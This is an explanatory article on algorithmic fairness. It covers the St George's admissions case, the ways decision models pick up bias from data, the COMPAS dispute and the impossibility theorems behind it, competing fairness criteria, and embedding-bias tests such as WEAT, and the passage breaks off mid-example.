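# Fairness in algorithmic decisions and the biases that machine learning picks up from data

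## How a program comes to treat people unfairly

Algorithmic fairness is a field in which computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers study programs that help to decide things about people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or release before trial. They study when these programs treat some groups worse than others without good reason, and what to do about it. Most of the programs are decision models, which have learned from past data to give each person a score or label that somebody then uses to decide. The usual worry is unfair treatment based on a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or ethics forbids certain distinctions.

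### The admissions program at St George's

One of the earliest known cases began in the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first reading of application forms. He found the reading slow, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, and hoped a program would be more consistent than his colleagues. He studied how he and the other assessors marked the forms, and wrote rules to imitate them. In 1979 the school had the program and the assessors grade that year's applicants, and their grades matched 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

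That first reading decided the outcome for most applicants. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, reported about 12 applicants for each place. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and made offers to roughly 70% of those. The application form didn't record race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three on average. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview solely because of their sex or racial origin.

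The discovery was partly luck. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school, and seeing an administrator enter applications. He asked the man to set one applicant to "male" and "Caucasian", and the program gave a score of 19. Lower scores were better, and this one was good enough for an interview. When the same applicant was set to "female" and "non-Caucasian", the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Collier wrote this down 34 years later, but the 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties the Commission found. He and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which published its report in February 1988. Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988) records that four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted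 the allegations as proven.

Nobody had stopped the program earlier, although the administrator complained in 1984 and a committee reviewed it. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential, and the committee let the program through. The makeup of the student body also did not suggest a problem, since 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that 37% of non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places after exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Many of these non-Caucasian students had been denied a place in the first round and then earned one with their grades, and the intake figures did not show this difference in how the two groups got in.

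Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program reproduced the selectors' existing prejudice without adding to it. That seems right on average, though a human panel has both lenient and harsh readers, while the program applied one penalty to everybody. The program also left evidence of the prejudice. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that an algorithm's disparities are easier to establish than a human gatekeeper's, because anyone with access can run the program again under controlled conditions. Collier had to make only two changes on a screen to test the program at St George's. To study the same question in the ordinary selection process, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, had to follow 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools. They found that a European surname predicted acceptance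 better than ethnic origin did. Still, the St George's program ran for four years before anybody outside the admissions office tested it this way.

### Features, labels, training and scores

Later writers often present the case as one of machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the school's old admission files as the program's training data. But according to the Commission's own report, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program himself, with negative weights for being female and for being non-Caucasian. In machine learning, the computer makes such adjustments without anyone having to enter the penalty by hand.

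It works roughly like this. The facts that a program receives about each person are the features: exam grades, say, or place of birth. The known answer for each past case is its label, here "interviewed" or "rejected". In the simplest kind of model the program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Training is the search for weights that bring the scores closest to the labels of past cases. One old method, least squares, picks the weights that minimize the sum of (score − label)². The user then sets a threshold, and whoever scores above it gets the interview.

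Suppose a group of past applicants all had the same grades, but the selectors interviewed 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. If interviews are labelled 1 and rejections 0, and the model can use sex as a feature, least squares will score women exactly 0.2 below men, because that gap fits the past decisions best. Least squares uses any pattern that helps reproduce the labels, whether the pattern reflects a prejudice or a qualification.

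A reader could spot the 0.2 in a model with only a handful of weights. Many current models combine their features through millions of weights, and hardly any of those means much by itself. An intelligible model is one whose workings a person can read and follow, as anyone with access could have read the 15-point penalty at St George's. An after-the-fact explanation is a separate account of an opaque model's output that someone produces after training, and it may misdescribe the model. Someone still has to read an intelligible model, and the Commission's main criticism of the staff at St George's was that many had no idea what the program contained.

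### Labels, samples, targets and proxies

Few people who build decision models set out to discriminate. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, that unintended discrimination is likely to be more common than deliberate discrimination and easier to overlook. They went through the steps of building a model and showed where unintended discrimination can arise.

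Prejudiced labels cause the same problem as at St George's, except that the model learns the prejudice from data. If an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. The labels don't have to come from formal decisions. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a 2013 finding that Google searches for African-American-sounding names brought up more advertisements hinting at an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names did. Presumably the system had learned which advertisements people clicked on. If so, the clicks were the labels, and the system learned the users' prejudices from them.

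Data can also be unrepresentative even when the labels are correct. Boston had a smartphone app, Street Bump, that used the phone's sensors to detect potholes and report them to the city. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out that the reports followed smartphone ownership, which was higher in the richer parts of town and lower where many old people lived. The map of potholes was therefore skewed, though each reported pothole may have been real. Police records have the same problem, with more at stake, because officers record more crime where they look harder for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how this skew can grow. A model trained on the records can send more patrols to a neighbourhood with average crime, the patrols then record more offences there, and the next round of training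 data is more skewed than the last.

A small group can also lose out because a model sees few examples of it. Suppose only a few of a firm's best workers are older, and they had different credentials from their younger colleagues when they were hired. Barocas and Selbst note that a model trained on the whole staff is unlikely to learn to value the older workers' credentials as much as the younger workers', because far more of the examples come from younger workers.

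A program can also treat people unfairly because of its target, the quantity that the model predicts. An employer who wants to predict which employees will be "good" must choose a stand-in that the firm can measure. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, the firm chooses "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further out, with worse transport, the model will score them lower even when they do the job better than others. Courts and police have a similar problem that is harder to avoid, because they want to predict crime but have data on arrests. More data does not solve this, since it only makes the model better at predicting arrests.

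A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode does in a city where ethnic groups live apart. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that built a tool to predict which workers would soon quit. The distance between a worker's home and workplace was one of its best predictors. Evolv knew that distance could be closely tied to race because of residential segregation, so it dropped the feature, but other companies kept it.

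Dropping one feature may not achieve much, and neither may withholding race and sex from the model. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, explains that many features which each reveal almost nothing can together reveal group membership reliably. For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and each of a set of unrelated yes-or-no features is "yes" for 55% of one group and 45% of the other. A guess at a person's group based on one feature will be right 55% of the time. A majority vote over 100 features will be right about 84% of the time, and a vote over 400 about 98%. A browsing history easily contains that many features. If the protected attribute helped the model match the labels, training will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining features.

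Barocas and Selbst sort these problems into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". Tainted labels and skewed samples make a model wrong about people, so there is, at least in principle, an error to fix. A proxy like commuting distance can cause trouble because it is accurate. Workers who live far away do quit sooner, and past discrimination is part of why they live there. American law on unintended discrimination lets an employer defend a practice as related to the job, and a more accurate model makes that defence look stronger.

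Bias can also come from the design of an algorithm, as *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues from several cases. In one, an official algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers in the United Kingdom had proposed in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school examinations. The paper, named after the students' protest slogan, reports that the algorithm tended to lower the grades of state school students, while private school students were more likely to see theirs rise. This matters for remedies because cleaner data would not fix a bad rule.

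### Two meanings of "bias"

Arguments about algorithmic fairness easily go wrong because the word "bias" has technical meanings as well as a moral one. In its strictest statistical sense, it means an error that leans consistently one way, as when a shop's delivery estimates are always a few hours too early. Machine learning researchers also use it more loosely for any regularity that a model relies on to get from past cases to new ones. Bias in this loose sense is not a fault. A spam filter that treats "millions of dollars for you" as a sign of spam is biased, but it could not sort new messages without relying on such patterns.

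Bias in the moral sense is a pattern that is wrong to act on, even if the pattern is real. For example, *Introduction* notes that younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason because they consider young people less to blame. Data can't establish whether the judges are right, because that depends on the purpose of sentencing.

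The moral sense also doesn't match the protected attributes exactly. Dutch insurers charged drivers more if their flat number contained a letter, such as 4A. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use this example because no discrimination statute mentions flat numbers. They keep "discrimination" mostly for the objectionable cases and call the neutral act of telling people apart "differentiation". They argue that the surcharge might still be unfair if it mostly affects people who are already badly off. That position seems reasonable, but it leaves a lot to judgement, and two careful people can disagree about whether to call the same regularity bias.

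### Words as lists of numbers

Programs also learn patterns from ordinary, unlabelled text. A standard way to let a program calculate with text is to represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector), called a word embedding. Researchers at Google released word2vec, the best-known early method for producing embeddings, in 2013. It starts by giving every word a random list of perhaps 300 numbers. Then it goes through a huge body of text word by word, adjusting the numbers slightly each time so that the word's vector becomes better at predicting the few words on either side and worse at predicting words drawn at random.

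After billions of these small adjustments, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" end up near each other because both occur around "patient" and "ward", although no one told the program anything about medicine. If the training text also uses "she" more often near "nurse" than near "doctor", the same process encodes that difference in the vectors. A link between two concepts that a model picks up from its training data is called a learned association.

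To say how near two vectors are, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. As an invented example with two-number vectors, suppose "woman" is (3, 4), "nurse" is (4, 3) and "engineer" is (4, −3). Each has length 5. The cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for "woman" and "nurse", and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 for "woman" and "engineer". Doubling every number in one of the vectors would not change these results, because the cosine depends only on direction. Researchers have used this measure to build counterparts to psychologists' tests of human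 prejudice.

### Counting the mistakes

A simpler question about a decision model is how often it errs, and about whom. In a hypothetical group of 100 borrowers, 20 will fail to repay. The base rate, which is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts, is therefore 20%. The model flags 24 of these borrowers as bad risks.

| | Model flags | Model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
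| Fails to repay | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Repays | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

"Positive" only means that the model flagged someone, even if being flagged is bad for that person. The model is right about 88 people in 100, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 80. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses, here 4 of 20 defaulters, or 20%. *Classification* calls the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. A stricter threshold for flagging would spare some of the eight good borrowers but miss more of the bad ones, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom.

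The table treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so when a program predicts arrests, a "true positive" is someone it flagged whom the police arrested, guilty or not. A bank's records have a different gap, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

If the same model judges a second group of 100 borrowers, 50 of whom will fail to repay, and makes mistakes at the same rates as before, it catches 40 of the 50 defaulters and wrongly flags 5 of the 50 good borrowers. About 89% of its flags in this group are correct (40 of 45), compared with 67% in the first group. This difference comes entirely from the groups' different default rates. A good borrower has the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group, but a flagged borrower in the first group is three times as likely to be a good one. Formal definitions of fairness differ on which of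 these two probabilities should be equal across groups.

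## What mathematics shows about measures of fairness

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a public argument broke out over which of these two probabilities should be equal in COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. The county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

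The news organisation ProPublica got two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters treated any score above 4 as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They counted:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
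| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people the police did not arrest again, COMPAS had flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those the police arrested again, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than black ones. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

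Northpointe rejected this. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later brand, equivant, the firm objected that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, and argued that the scores were equally accurate for both. It relied on predictive value (the last row of the table), since flagged defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. Among people who did not reoffend, ProPublica measured the share COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. This raised the base rates and predictive values but had little effect on the error rates, because each error rate is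 calculated only from people who reoffended or only from people who did not.

According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four teams of scholars then independently asked whether any score could satisfy both sides. All four concluded that no score could do so as long as the two groups of defendants had different rearrest rates.

### Equal selection, equal errors and equal meaning

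Proving this required exact definitions. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is 1 if the person has the outcome, and D is 1 if the program flags the person. Both Y and D are 0 otherwise. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the program flags a member of group a.

Equal selection rates, which researchers also call demographic parity or statistical parity, means that the program flags the same share of each group:

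P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity, which requires selecting the same percentage of people from each group, suits hiring or university admission better than criminal justice. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls it difficult to motivate for predicting reoffending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it on two grounds. An employer could choose carefully from one group and carelessly from the other and still meet the requirement, as long as the percentages matched. And a lender who knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to those people, would fail to meet it whenever repayment rates differed between groups.

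They proposed equal error rates instead, under the name "equalized odds":

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (y = 0) and the same share of people with the outcome whom the program correctly identifies (y = 1). A perfect predictor always meets this condition. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version, "equal opportunity", which applies only to people who would earn the good outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in either group. A developer can meet either condition without retraining the model by giving each group its own cut-off and, for equalized odds, sometimes adding a little randomness. This requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision.

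Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, is what Northpointe had in mind:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Calibration asks for the same thing at every score s, so that a 7 means the same risk for everybody:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If one group's flagged members mostly have 9s and 10s and the other's mostly have 5s and 6s, flags will be correct more often in the first group, even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both.

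### The identity behind the conflict

Chouldechova showed with a few lines of algebra why COMPAS could not pass both tests. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pN, and the program catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. If PPV is the positive predictive value, then every true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

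FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups share the same PPV and the same FNR but have different base rates, the false positive rates have to differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (60% correct) | 500 | 300 |
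| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | about 0.17 |

Moving the cut-off doesn't eliminate the gap in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of 20,000 people with these same base rates and a calibrated score, in which a gap remained at every cut-off.

The COMPAS counts necessarily satisfy the identity. About 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended by ProPublica's definition, compared with 39% of the white defendants. That difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white ones, which accounts for most of the remaining gap.

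These measures cannot all be equal across the groups, so Chouldechova compares the options. In the example above, the program could keep its PPV of 0.6 and lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17, but it would then flag only 26% of the people in that group who have the outcome. For COMPAS, she calculated that the same change would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ. ProPublica reported that when she reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, flags remained 59% correct for white defendants and went from 63% to 69% correct for black defendants. County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

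Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect penalties. Suppose people who are flagged receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then (maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates). With ProPublica's rates, and a choice between no jail and twelve months, the difference is about two and a half months. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a flag were still 1.72 times higher for black defendants who did not reoffend than for white ones.

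### A theorem with two exceptions

Chouldechova's identity covers yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions. Calibration within groups means that scores match actual rates in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't have it. No scores can meet all three conditions unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

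The proof is short. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If p differs between them, the equation holds for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

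Neither exception helps much in practice. Programs that predict human behaviour are never perfect. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score always meets the conditions, but it doesn't distinguish one person from another. Finding the most accurate scores that still meet the conditions can be computationally hard.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. Suppose half of women and 30% of men are carriers, and the test is calibrated. If carriers of both sexes have an average risk score of 0.6, non-carriers will average 0.40 among women and about 0.17 among men. The example involves no prejudice, and doctors estimating the risks by hand would face the same constraint.

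Equal selection rates also conflict with other measures of fairness when groups have different base rates. A calibrated score averages to each group's base rate, so the groups' average scores differ. Equal error rates can still produce unequal selection rates. For example, a program that correctly flags 60% of people with the outcome and wrongly flags 20% of those without it will flag 40% of a group with a base rate of 0.5, but 32% of a group with a base rate of 0.3.

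### How much room the theorems leave

These results concern exact equality, but a court or a bank might accept approximate equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. How restrictive this is depends on what counts as "nearly". Chouldechova found that letting the predictive values in the COMPAS data differ by five percentage points allowed quite a wide range of error rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 empirical study which found that small violations often let a model satisfy several criteria approximately, and that better models had more room to do so. The paper itself treats the conflict as a budget, in which the designer of a calibrated score must divide a total amount of imbalance between people with the outcome and people without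 it. In the disease example, the designer could close the gap between healthy women and healthy men, but this would open a gap between female and male carriers.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply different criteria at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the scores calibrated and require equal error rates only for the yes-or-no flags based on them. They give conditions under which suitable scores exist. A judge can then take the score at face value, but not the flag alone, because the flag's predictive value will differ between groups.

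The 2026 paper drops the assumption, shared by all the earlier theorems, that base rates are fixed. People may behave differently once they know the rule, and the paper constructs rules that achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value, even when the groups face quite different costs. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so unless prediction is perfect, such a rule can only work by making the groups' base rates equal. This is conceivable for loan repayment or tax compliance, but not for an inherited disease.

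*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) suggests that the conflict between fairness criteria is broader, extending the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them. It also shows that if base rates differ between groups, removing information about group membership from a model's inputs, both overall and within each outcome class, removes everything the inputs could predict.

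### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Withholding race or sex from the model would be simpler, but this can fail when other data act as proxies for them. Suppose 100 people from a blue group and 100 from a green group once applied for jobs, all equally well qualified. Of the blue applicants, 80 lived in the north of the city and 20 in the south. Of the green applicants, 20 lived in the north and 80 in the south. The managers hired 60% of the blue applicants and 30% of the green ones, wherever they lived.

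A developer now deletes the group from these records and trains a model on postcodes. The managers hired 54 of the 100 northerners (48 blue, 6 green) and 36 of the 100 southerners (12 blue, 24 green), so the model gives northerners a score of 0.54 and southerners 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a similar set of new applicants, it accepts everyone from the north and nobody from the south, which means 80% of the blue group and 20% of the green group. The gap between the groups is now 60 percentage points, twice the managers' gap of 30. Deleting the group still helped somewhat, because a model that knew it would have accepted every blue applicant and no green one.

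Deleting a protected attribute can also hurt the people it should protect when the attribute makes predictions more accurate. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with the same score. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. A judge who applied one cut-off to these sex-blind scores would lock up some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward didn't use it. Wisconsin does use sex-specific scores, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016 because it made the estimates more accurate.

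### Comparing people instead of groups

All the criteria so far are averages over groups, and an average can look fine while a program treats particular people badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, under which a program must treat similar people similarly. Formally, for any two people x and x′,

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the program makes each possible decision about x, D is the distance between two such sets, and d measures how different two people are for the task. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which d depends partly on the difference in job experience, divided by the largest difference in the data. If d depended only on experience and the largest difference were 20 years, two applicants whose experience differed by two years would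 have d = 0.1. Their chances of an interview could then differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Someone has to choose d, the measure of how similar two people are, before the formula can be applied. This is hard because people disagree about questions such as whether a B from a struggling school is as good as an A from a rich one. Individual fairness may also leave group differences unchanged. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) notes that treating students of similar preparedness alike need not produce fairness between groups.

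Counterfactual fairness compares each person with an imagined version of themselves. Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether the prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. In the notation of *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the condition is

p(ŷₐ(u) | x, a) = p(ŷₐ′(u) | x, a)

The left side is the probability of a prediction ŷ for a person with features x and group a. The right side is the probability of the same prediction for that person if their group had been a′. Here u stands for background facts that group membership doesn't cause. Unlike deletion, this test also allows the other features to change. If a green applicant had been blue, they would probably have lived in the north, so the postcode model fails the test.

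Kusner and colleagues argue that purely statistical criteria can't reveal how unfairness comes about. Hardt and colleagues had already proved a similar limit on their own proposal, showing that two situations can have identical statistics for group, outcome and prediction but differ in what causes what and in whether they seem fair. The causal approach, however, needs a model of what group membership affects, and data can rarely show which model is correct. It is also unclear what it means to hold someone's "background facts" fixed while changing their race from birth.

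### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel think most of these criteria are poor measures of fairness. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if necessary, and then apply one threshold, based on costs and benefits, to everybody. If preventing a violent crime is worth four times the cost of detaining one person, a court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 25%.

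Applying the same risk threshold to everyone generally produces unequal error rates. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so more black defendants are above any given threshold, including some who would not have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures in reverse, but its reasoning, in which white defendants face the stricter standard, works only in this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail, while a black defendant with a 30% risk would go home. If victims mostly come from the same communities as offenders, black communities would suffer more crime as a result.

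Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a false positive rate can fall for bad reasons. Suppose 1,000 black defendants would not reoffend and a court detains 400 of them, a rate of 40%. The police then start arresting people for minor drug offences and bring in 600 more black defendants who would not reoffend, all of whom the court releases. The rate drops to 25%, although the court still detains the same 400 people. Worse prediction can have a similar effect. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk estimates for black defendants less precise, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only once the estimates were barely better than chance.

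The paper also criticises calibration, because calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. A bank that wants to avoid black customers could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in riskier areas. In 2023 Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues expanded the paper with an example from college admissions, in which several popular fairness criteria led to a class that was less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted.

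Hardt and colleagues argued in 2016 that requiring equal error rates moves the burden of poor prediction from the protected group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. Srebro, a coauthor, told ProPublica that otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that in Broward the estimates ranked black defendants by risk about as accurately as white ones, so poor data on black defendants does not explain the gap in error rates. Their reply weakens the argument about incentives, but Srebro's complaint still applies because, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants still face detention more often than white defendants.

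A single threshold also depends on accurate risk estimates, but these estimates predict arrests rather than crimes. Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of committing a crime, and the police would have a 75% chance of catching the first and a 50% chance of catching the second. Their risks of arrest are then 30% and 20%, so a threshold of 25% jails only the first, though both are equally likely to offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that this problem has no easy solution, and suggest predicting violent offences, where they expect arrests to be less skewed. Chouldechova acknowledges that unequal policing also distorts measured error rates. According to FBI figures she cites, the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some apparent false positives probably did reoffend.

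The objection seems strong against legally requiring equal error rates, as a failed 2019 Idaho bill would have done for pretrial scores. It is weaker against measuring error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detention might do more social harm when the defendant is black, which could justify separate thresholds. Nobody can weigh that possibility without knowing which defendants the errors affect.

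### Which error matters more

Which measure of fairness matters most depends on how the algorithm is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look. In a detention decision, a false positive jails someone who would not have offended, so there is a stronger case for equal false positive rates. Calibration matters most for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise suggest looking for calibrated scores that also satisfy balance for whichever class suffers the more serious errors.

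Even within one courtroom, people disagree widely about how bad the two errors are relative to each other. If releasing someone who reoffends is k times as bad as jailing someone who would not have, and correct decisions add no benefit of their own, the formula of Corbett-Davies and Goel gives 1/(1 + k) as the risk above which to jail someone. Chouldechova cites estimates of k for criminal justice that run from 2.6 to above 15, which correspond to thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer would make k one tenth and the threshold 91%.

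## Measuring prejudice in word embeddings

### Timing people's associations

In 1998 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers people's associations from how fast they sort words. Names of flowers and insects, pleasant words such as "rainbow" and unpleasant ones such as "vomit" appear on a screen one at a time. In one round, the participant presses one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. In the other round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are slower in the second round, and psychologists take the delay as a sign that these people link flowers with pleasant things.

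To get an effect size, the psychologists subtract the mean (logarithmic) reaction time of one round from that of the other and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the times vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Greenwald's 32 participants produced an effect of 1.35 for flowers and insects. That bias is harmless, but 26 participants also found it easier to pair European American names than African American names with pleasant words, with an effect of 1.17.

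### From reaction times to cosines

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which the journal Science published in 2017, ran the same comparisons on word embeddings. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, the test takes the mean similarity to one attribute set minus the mean similarity to the other:

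s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The test then compares the two target sets:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size uses means instead of sums, and divides by the standard deviation across all the target words:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

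In an invented example with two-number vectors, "pleasant" is (1, 0) and "unpleasant" is (0, 1). All the vectors have a length of about 1, so a target word's cosine with "pleasant" is roughly its first number, and its cosine with "unpleasant" is roughly its second.

| Target word | Vector | Cosine with "pleasant" | Cosine with "unpleasant" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
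| daisy | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| wasp | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| ant | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The flowers average 0.1 and the insects −0.1, a difference of 0.2. The standard deviation of the four values is √(0.08/4), or about 0.141, so the effect size is about 1.41. (Some researchers divide by one less than the number of words, here three, which gives 1.22. The choice matters little for longer lists.)

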